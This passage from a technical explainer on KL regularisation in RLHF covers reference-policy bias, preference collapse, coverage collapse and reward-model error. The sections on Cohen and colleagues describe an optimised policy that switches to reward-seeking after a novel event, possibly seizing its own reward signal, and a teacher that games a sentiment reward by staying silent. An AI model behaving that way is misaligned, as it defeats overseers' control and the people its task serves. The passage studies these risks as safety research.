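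The usual reference policy may not be a safe choice, for two reasons. First, it has biases, which the penalty passes on to the fine-tuned policy. Second, it only imitates people, so the fine-tuned policy can stay close to it while doing things that none of those people would do.

### The reference policy's tilt survives training

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model has learned this exactly. When the reference policy gives one of the two, it gives A only 20% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out what the reweighting formula does in such cases. At β = 1, it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by the share of people who prefer that answer, then rescales:

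$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.27.$$

The trained model gives A 27% of the time even though the reward model is perfect and training has reached its optimum, so more preference data would not help.

Training at least moved this model in the right direction. The result is worse when the reference policy already favors the majority view. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, the trained model gives A 86% of the time, which is even further from 60%. The formula adds the two tilts in log-odds, so training amplifies a majority view that the reference policy already overrepresents.

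Raising β cannot fix this for every prompt. At a β of about 4.4, the model that started at 20% would reach 60%, but the one that started at 80% would reach 96%. At β = 10, even a model that started at 50% would reach 98% for a 60% preference. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a strong penalty keeps the model close to its less aligned original, while a weak one lets its responses become less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that loss of variety to the reward term, since the penalty only opposes the pressure that the reward creates. Both terms can be at fault, the reference policy mostly when β is small and the reward mostly when β is large.

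Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically disregards a minority view. They sampled pairs of responses from two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. The reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

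This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to shrink exponentially with length. Two responses with the same opinion could differ a millionfold in probability because one is a paragraph longer. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A proper test would add up the probabilities of all the responses that express each opinion.

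*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents collapse, but only in the sense that no response's probability falls to exactly zero. This is a weak guarantee, because it still holds if the model expresses a view only once in a billion responses.

### Other ways of measuring closeness

KL is one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses. Xiao and colleagues argue that no f-divergence removes the bias. If people split evenly between A and B, both answers earn the same reward, so policies differ only in their penalty. The penalty is lowest when the policy doesn't change, so a model that starts out choosing A 20% of the time still does so after training.

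When the rewards differ, the optimum for a smooth $f$ (as long as it gives every response some probability) is

$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,(f')^{-1}\big(\beta(r(x,y) - \lambda)\big),$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference probability still multiplies the result. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works this out for forward KL, which swaps the two distributions in the usual penalty, and finds a multiplier of $1/(\beta(\lambda - r))$. In the 60% example, forward KL gives A 28% of the time instead of 27%.

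The choice of divergence has more effect on how quickly a model concentrates on its highest-scoring answer. Raising an answer's probability from 20% to 99% takes a reward gap, multiplied by β, of about 6 under the usual penalty and about 80 under forward KL. So *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) can reasonably present other divergences as a way to preserve diversity in RLVR, even though they leave the tilt in place.

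GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They find that both directions of KL tend to produce concentrated policies under common settings, such as a weak penalty, and that correctly optimising the objective should have this result. They remedy this by redefining the target to include several good answers, which works with either direction of KL.

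### Matching people's preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the trained model give A exactly 60% of the time. They added an unknown function $R(\pi)$ to the reward, wrote down the condition for an optimum, and required the solution to be proportional to $e^{r}$. This leads to a differential equation,

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0,$$

whose solution is $R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. The terms with constants do not affect the optimum, which leaves $-\ln\pi$. Its average over the model's responses is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The reference policy has dropped out of the objective, and so has its tilt.

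The reference policy also supplies the model's ability to write. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it produces. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching. Llama-2-7B sometimes answered by repeating "thank". Almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and together they can outweigh the sensible ones even if each scores badly.

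Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for responses whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and apply a KL penalty to the rest. This restores readable text, but a minority view that the reference policy rarely produces may fall below the threshold and be excluded from the entropy term.

The revised method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The Llama figure comes from β = 1, and at β = 10 the largest reduction was 13%. The Llama model's responses also became less varied by the entropy measure, which is odd for a method designed to spread them out. At most settings, they were also about twice as long.

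*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts and gives each its own weight. One part favours entropy, and the other favours responses to which the reference policy gives high probability. Halving the weight on the reference policy in the 60% example would raise the probability of A from 27% to 43%. Models trained with this method expressed a wider range of societal views and were more accurate on hard problems that allowed repeated attempts.

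Developers can also keep the usual penalty and change the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model, that training reaches a desired distribution exactly if the reward compensates for whatever the reference policy underweights. In the example, A's reward would need to exceed B's by 1.79 instead of 0.41. Developers would have to know the right proportions in advance to set such a reward.

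For factual questions, a model clearly should not match the proportions of people's preferences. If 56% of raters prefer a flattering falsehood, a model that matched them would tell it 56% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want models to match preferences only where no single answer is correct.

Matching is more attractive for questions of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences, so developers shouldn't treat them as noise. But over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or how to read an underspecified prompt. Someone who wants a short answer is poorly served by a model that gives short answers to a random 40% of its users. It would be better for the model to ask what the person wants or adapt to them.

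Vote shares also don't measure how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average benefit users get from an alignment method with what they would get from the best policy within the same KL distance of the reference. It proves that standard RLHF can fall short of that policy by an arbitrarily large factor when comparisons are sampled in a correlated way. Matching vote shares suits a model that simulates a survey, but it seems a poor default for an assistant.

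### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Xiao and colleagues deal mostly with answers that the reference policy already gives fairly often. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, worry about acts that trustworthy people would never perform. A base model imitates people, and good imitation makes KL(people ‖ model) small. The RLHF penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small. For safety, we also want KL(policy ‖ people) to be small.

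A policy can be close to a base model that is itself close to people, and still be far from people, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so two towns that are both near a third can't be far from each other. Suppose that people never press a certain button, but a model that imitates them presses it 1% of the time. KL(people ‖ model) is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If a policy also presses the button 1% of the time, KL(policy ‖ model) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

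The infinity exaggerates the danger of a 1% chance, but an optimiser can make even very unlikely acts certain. Doing so for an act of probability $p$ requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for an act with a chance of one in 22,000, and 20 nats is enough for one in 485 million. The penalty therefore restrains a policy only if the imitator gives bad acts extremely low probabilities.

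### Why an ideal imitator cannot rule out simple acts

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian imitator will not do this in new situations. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. Each hypothesis is a program, and an $n$-bit program starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler hypotheses count for more.

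For any hypothesis that fits the demonstrator's past behaviour, and any event that has never happened, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues reward. The two programs made the same predictions about the past, so past data cannot favour one over the other. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which is enough to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant. Its weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.

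The same construction works for every hypothesis, so once the event occurs, the imitator assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to a permanent switch. A policy that copies the imitator until the event and pursues reward afterwards has a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. This bound does not grow with the number of steps, because each further step of the new behaviour raises the probability that the imitator assigns to more of it.

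The argument needs three more premises to establish a danger. Near-maximal reward must require bad behaviour, as it might if an agent could seize control of its own reward signal. The policies that achieve it must have short descriptions, which is plausible because "maximise this number" is a short instruction even when carrying it out is complicated. And the agent must be capable enough to find such a policy, because the theorem proves only that a high-reward policy close to the base model exists.

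Neither better demonstrators nor more data helps much. The bound does not depend on the demonstrators' character. More data makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, which raises Δ, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Resetting the reference policy during training would make matters worse by giving the optimiser a new budget.

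Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another f-divergence, would also be worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, so a policy can stay within the limit while taking actions that the reference policy would never take, which any finite limit on KL divergence rules out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

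An ideal Bayesian would be less certain in situations far from its data, but real neural networks may not be. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks became more certain far from the demonstrations. The KL penalty then became very large and pulled the robots towards the networks' bad guesses. These networks predicted continuous movements with a bell curve, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a good reason to test the theory on one.

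### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues ran such a test with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. A separate sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to raise the total score over a 256-token episode.

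A fixed penalty per token had not worked. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher never learned. The team instead built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

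The teachers with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns also leave room for more turns, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. The teachers with 10 nats could not force complete silence, but they used almost all of their nats moving towards it. In both cases, most of the nats were used in the first few replies, and staying silent after that took few more, as expected from the proof.

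When the team doubled the episode to 512 tokens but kept the total KL budget the same, the average KL per token halved. Empty replies were still about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A model's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low, so developers should report the total.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the untrained model over the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat teacher in 89%. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82%. Each increase in optimisation made the conversation worse, despite the penalty.

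Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, though they did not check the training data. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from the people who wrote that data than from the base model that imitates them. But base models also tend to continue any pattern in the preceding text, and a run of blank turns is easy to continue, so the result may come more from repetition than from uncertainty about what teachers do.

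The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push a base model towards simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the base model. It did not test the premise that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward. Silence is simple and was probably the best strategy here, but it was a coincidence that this particular reward favoured a simple strategy.

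### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen had developed in earlier work. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If a person would choose A 70% of the time and B 30% under one hypothesis, and A 60% and B 40% under another, the imitator chooses A with 60% probability and B with 30%. With the remaining 10% probability, it asks a human for help.

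If the set includes the truth, the imitator never gives an act more probability than the real demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator, a guarantee that the triangle inequality did not provide. If the demonstrator would never perform an act, no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

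A wide enough set of models includes the true one with high probability, and the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a language model. One option is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. A policy that stays close to human behavior may also never do much better than people do.

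Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL penalty and make the agent wary of novelty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore avoids untried schemes, which could gain it little and which it believes could lose it a lot. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls below a threshold, and also at random times, less and less often, to learn. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This agent, too, is an ideal that no computer could run exactly.

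*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give cautious scores, so that a policy gains less by exploiting its mistakes. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without it. Without the penalty, the objective no longer favors the reference policy's likely outputs, but it depends entirely on the reward model, and the experiments offer no guarantee about actions that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

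## Good responses the base model rarely produces

A base model can also err by giving a good response, such as a correct proof or a tactful refusal, so little probability that it almost never appears. In the reweighting formula, enough reward can raise the probability of any response that starts above zero, but reinforcement learning and best-of-N can reward a response only after sampling it.

If the right answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a thousand samples all miss it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Cutting that risk to 1% takes about 4,600 samples. A training run that draws 16 responses per prompt would produce the right answer on only 1.6% of its visits to that prompt, and when every response earns zero reward, the run has nothing to reinforce.

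Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. For one prompt it is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that a single sample is right, and the reported figure averages over prompts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of pass@k against k, because pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. For example, if a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, both figures become 50%.

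### Two measures of coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. The fraction is the expected number of draws until one of them appears, so a lower value is better, and it helps to think of $C_\pi$ as a cost. Best-of-N misses every optimal response with probability at most $C_\pi/N$. In the example above the cost is 1,000, so the bound for 4,600 samples is 22%, when the true figure is 1%.

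Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a different measure, the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the model and $\pi$ is a distribution worth matching, such as the training text or an expert's answers. The profile is the share of $\pi$'s responses that are at least N times less likely under $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi$. Chen and colleagues prove that a low profile is, in general, necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed with around N samples.

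The two measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose each prompt has one right answer, and the model gives it in half its samples on 90% of prompts but only once in 100,000 samples on the other 10%. Its response coverage cost is about 10,000, because the hard prompts dominate the average. Its profile at N = 1,000, measured against an expert who is always right, is 10%, the share of hard prompts.

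Differences in wording can make the profile look bad even when the model is often right. Suppose the model is right half the time but spreads that probability evenly over 1,000 phrasings, while the expert always uses the same one. The model then gives the expert's phrasing a probability of 1 in 2,000, so the profile at N = 1,000 is 100%, the worst possible value, although the response coverage cost is only 2. Where only the final answer matters, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of answers instead of whole responses, which can only lower the profile. But the profile needs no reward, so researchers can use it to describe a base model before choosing a task.

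### Lower loss, worse coverage

Cross-entropy is the average of $\ln(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$ over training text with distribution $\pi_D$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model $\hat\pi$. The coverage profile measures how often the same log-ratio reaches $\ln N$, so it can rise even as cross-entropy falls.

Suppose 90% of problems follow one rule, 10% follow the opposite rule, and the model can't tell which rule a problem follows. If it uses each rule half the time, its loss is 0.69. Its loss is lowest, at 0.33, when it uses the common rule 90% of the time. Reducing the loss from 0.69 to 0.33 this way lowers the probability of the right answer on the rarer problems from 50% to 10%, and raises the profile at N = 4 from zero to 10%.

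Chen and colleagues based an experiment on this principle. They trained small transformers to find a path through a layered graph. Most layers had only one node that led onwards, but two layers had two, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered. In 90% of the graphs, the correct path took the even node in an even-numbered layer and the odd node in an odd-numbered layer, and in the other 10% this rule was reversed. The model could have worked out which rule applied from a parity calculation over half of the graph's nodes, but this was too hard for it to learn. The loss fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, and then declined as the model got worse at the rarer kind.

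For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing a checkpoint by tournament, taking the one whose largest coverage shortfall against any other checkpoint was smallest. This gave a better starting point for best-of-N than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. They designed the task to bring out the effect, so the results don't show how often ordinary pretraining behaves this way. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of graph is well calibrated when it gives the rarer rule a 10% probability, so good calibration can conflict with good coverage.

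### A bound that fails for long outputs

A low enough KL divergence does guarantee coverage. For any N of at least $e$ (about 2.72),

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

This KL divergence averages over the data, so it runs in the opposite direction to the penalty in RLHF. The bound follows from the quantity $\ln\rho - 1 + 1/\rho$, where $\rho = \pi_D/\hat\pi$. This quantity is never negative, and its average over the data is at most the KL divergence. For every response that the model underweights by a factor of $N$ or more, it is at least $\ln N - 1 = \ln(N/e)$. If such responses made up a larger share of the data than the bound allows, they alone would push the average above the KL divergence.

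With a divergence of 0.5 nats, the bound limits the share of responses underweighted a thousandfold to 8.5%. But the divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token answer has a divergence of 20 nats, and the bound becomes 340%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. To lower the bound to 10%, N would have to be about $10^{87}$.

Chen and colleagues exhibit pairs of distributions that almost reach the general bound, so a better proof could not improve it much. Yet trained models do much better than the bound. In a second graph task, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, KL divergence after training grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile stayed the same. About 94% of the graphs were easy, and 5% followed a rule too hard to learn. A model that guesses at every fork of a hard graph incurs a loss of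 ln 2 each time, so its loss grows with the number of forks, but the hard graphs remain 5% of the total.

The coverage principle is Chen and colleagues' name for the general pattern: next-token prediction learns coverage faster than it lowers cross-entropy. For a model $\hat\pi$ that gives $n$ training examples the highest likelihood within its class $\Pi$, and for N of at least 8, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

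$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\ln N}\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\ln \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi, c\ln N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor, $c$ is another constant, and $\mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\varepsilon)$ is the number of distributions needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\varepsilon$ in log-probability. The bound has no explicit factor for length, and it shrinks as N grows, because a model loses at least $\ln N$ of log-likelihood on every training example that it underweights by N. If it underweighted many examples this much, some other model would have had a higher likelihood.

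The last term accounts for events that don't appear in the data. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and doesn't occur in 500 examples. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, even though the model misses only a thousandth of the distribution. The gap is small on average, but that doesn't help someone whose question falls in it.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues also assume that pretraining and post-training use the same mix of prompts. Most importantly, the model learns to cover its corpus, which may rarely contain good answers. If the training text answers correctly 10% of the time and the model fails to cover 2% of that text at N/10, the resulting error can reach 20% at N. A misconception that makes correct answers rare in the corpus therefore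 magnifies the effect of any gaps in the model's coverage.

### How training can lose the best response

Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can pass through policies that almost never produce the highest-scoring response, even when the starting model has decent coverage. This can happen on the way to the optimum of the RLHF objective, where that response is always at least as likely as under the reference policy.

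REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO and most other reinforcement learning for language models, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. In the simplest setting, each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. An exact gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

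In one example, the best response to a prompt has a reward of 1 and a probability of one sixth. A runner-up has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of one half, and thousands of responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining third. The average reward is 0.62. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 1/6 × 0.38, or 0.06, and the runner-up's at 1/2 × 0.28, or 0.14. The runner-up's logit rises so much faster that the best response becomes less likely. If training continues along the exact gradient, the best response's probability drops below 1% while the average reward climbs towards 0.9. Recovery is then very slow, because a rare response with a small advantage contributes little to the gradient.

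Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove how severe it can get. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt, rewards no greater than 1 and a base model whose coverage cost is at most 6, on which REINFORCE passes through a policy $\pi_t$ with

$$C_{\pi_t} = \exp\!\left(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\right)$$

before it settles within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". Leaving those aside, tightening the tolerance from 1/64 to 1/400 moves the exponent from 8 to 20. The number of steps is at least of order $C_{\pi_t}/(\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which the theorem caps at 1/5. Expected reward rises throughout the collapse, so a developer watching the reward curve would see steady progress followed by a long plateau. Best-of-N would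 have found the best response in a handful of draws from the base model.

The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not explain the collapse in coverage, and it holds for a KL penalty of any strength. The penalty has no effect at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical. The final policy can come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum only if the penalty coefficient $1/\beta$ is of order $\varepsilon$ or smaller, and a penalty that weak takes effect only after coverage has collapsed. A strong penalty would prevent the collapse, but it would also keep the policy from getting that close to the maximum.

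The theorem concerns one constructed problem, and a worst case can be rare. Some evidence suggests that something similar may happen to real models. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a pattern, reported by several groups, in which pass@1 rises after SFT and RLVR while pass@k falls. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and code.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. The base model's advantage with many attempts was clearest for Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With 128 attempts per task, the base model solved over 85% of tasks and the post-trained one 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model always solved from zero to 26.0%, but it also raised the share that the model never solved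 from 12.4% to 44.0%. In 36 of the 42 pairings of model and benchmark, the base model gained more from extra attempts, by a measure that adjusts for pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt). For the smallest models, the same measure often favoured the post-trained version at eight attempts or fewer, but in most of these cases it shifted towards the base model as the number of attempts grew to 128.

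So post-training amplified errors of omission on many tasks while correcting them on others. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple system prompt and a more lenient parser for tool calls. They withheld this help from the post-trained models because it made them worse, and they also turned off those models' reasoning mode. The base models' result depends heavily on the help. Averaged over eight base models, it raised pass@32 on a function-calling benchmark from 15% to 49%. Some of that gain presumably comes from the lenient parser accepting calls that would otherwise have been rejected, but it also means that a response can be rare under one prompt and common under another. The results also don't identify coverage collapse as the cause, since the developers haven't fully disclosed their training recipes. And "never solved" means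 no success in 128 attempts, which would happen 28% of the time on a task with a 1% success rate.

### Moving the reference policy

Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong and moving the reference. Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference $\pi_t$, and the round aims for the policy proportional to $\pi_t e^{\beta r}$ with a modest β. If each round reached its target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

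$$\pi_t(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{t\beta r(x,y)}, \qquad J^\star - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\ln C_{\text{base}}}{\beta t},$$

where $J$ is expected reward and $J^\star$ its maximum. This is the same policy that a single run with strength $t\beta$ would aim for. The destination hasn't changed, but training now approaches it in short steps, and the best response becomes more likely with each one. The base model's coverage enters only through its logarithm, so a cost of 1,000 adds about 6.9 to the numerator.

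Real rounds end with some error, and errors compound. The main theorem tolerates a divergence from each round's target of up to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi^\star_{\beta,t}) \le \frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\ln(eT)},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\pi^\star_{\beta,t}$ the target. The final policy is then within $\ln(2C_{\text{base}})/(\beta T)$ of the maximum reward, and on most prompts no policy along the way produces optimal responses less than half as often as the base model did.

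This condition is demanding. With a coverage coefficient of 1,000, a β of 1 and a target 0.05 below the maximum, the theorem requires 153 rounds. Each must end within about $10^{-10}$ nats of its target, and the coverage guarantee then holds for about 80% of prompts. By contrast, Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round. Their proofs that practical algorithms can meet the condition with a reasonable amount of computation assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of frozen features, that the reward is linear in the same features, and that a response is a single unit instead of a string of tokens. Under these assumptions, the number of gradient steps for a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, grows in proportion to $C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithms and the scale of the features,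 instead of exponentially.

Developers had adopted resets before this theory existed. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), long runs stalled or suddenly got worse at programming problems, and resetting the reference policy and the optimiser's internal state restored progress. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the original reference. If training converges, the two methods have the same optimum at every stage, but resets did better, which fits the idea that the path training takes affects the result.

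However, the theorem assumes that the reward is correct. Cohen and colleagues objected to resets because the reward may be wrong and each reset gives the optimiser a fresh KL budget. If the reward favours a flaw by 0.1, then 153 exact rounds at a β of 1 would multiply the flaw's odds by about four million. Resets make sense with a trustworthy checker, but with a learned reward model they remove the restraint that was supposed to limit the damage from its mistakes.

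### When the reward model is wrong about rare answers

Reward models learn mostly from responses that the base or SFT model tends to write, so they have the least evidence about responses it rarely writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, quantify the cost. Let $r^\star$ be the true reward, between 0 and $R_{\max}$ (which is at least 1), and $\hat r$ the reward model's estimate. For a given prompt, define the reward error and the coverage coefficient of a target policy $\pi^\star$ as

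$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[(\hat r(y) - r^\star(y))^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If the reference policy is right with probability $p$, and the target policy gives only those right answers in the same relative proportions, the coefficient $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}$ is $1/p$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error on the target policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$. The error on a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of only a thousandth in the measured error, so the reward model can be badly wrong about that response and still have a low measured error.

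No algorithm can avoid this cost in the worst case. For any method of choosing a response $\hat y$ from the model's samples and scores, and any $\mathcal{C}^\star$ from 16 up to the largest coefficient that any policy has, there is a problem with that reward error and a target policy whose coefficient is at most $\mathcal{C}^\star$, where

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat y) \ge \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\star\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

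With a typical reward error of 0.01, the unavoidable loss can be 0.08 if the base model produces the right answer 1 time in 1,000, and 0.79 if it does so 1 time in 100,000.

Best-of-N often does worse than this limit. Once N is at least of order $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$, its shortfall satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{BoN}}) \lesssim R_{\max}\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

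Increasing the number of samples N raises the chance of including a good response, which shrinks the first term of the bound, but it also raises the chance of including a bad response with a mistakenly high score. At the best choice of N, the bound is $(R_{\max}\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}))^{1/3}$, and a matching lower bound shows that best-of-N can't in general improve on this dependence on the reward error. On a set of school mathematics problems with a public reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

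Huang, Block and colleagues reach the limit, up to a constant factor, with a method that replaces the KL penalty by one based on chi-squared divergence, $D_{\chi^2} = \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2]$. The coverage coefficient is exactly $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, so the penalty charges a policy for the quantity that magnifies reward error. The optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\{0,\; \beta(\hat r(y) - \lambda)\},$$

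where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a suitable β and enough samples, the shortfall is $\lesssim\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$, and further sampling does not push it above that guarantee.

The same penalty works during training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add it to DPO by changing one line of the loss. Given $n$ preference pairs, their method produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies, for every target policy at once and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

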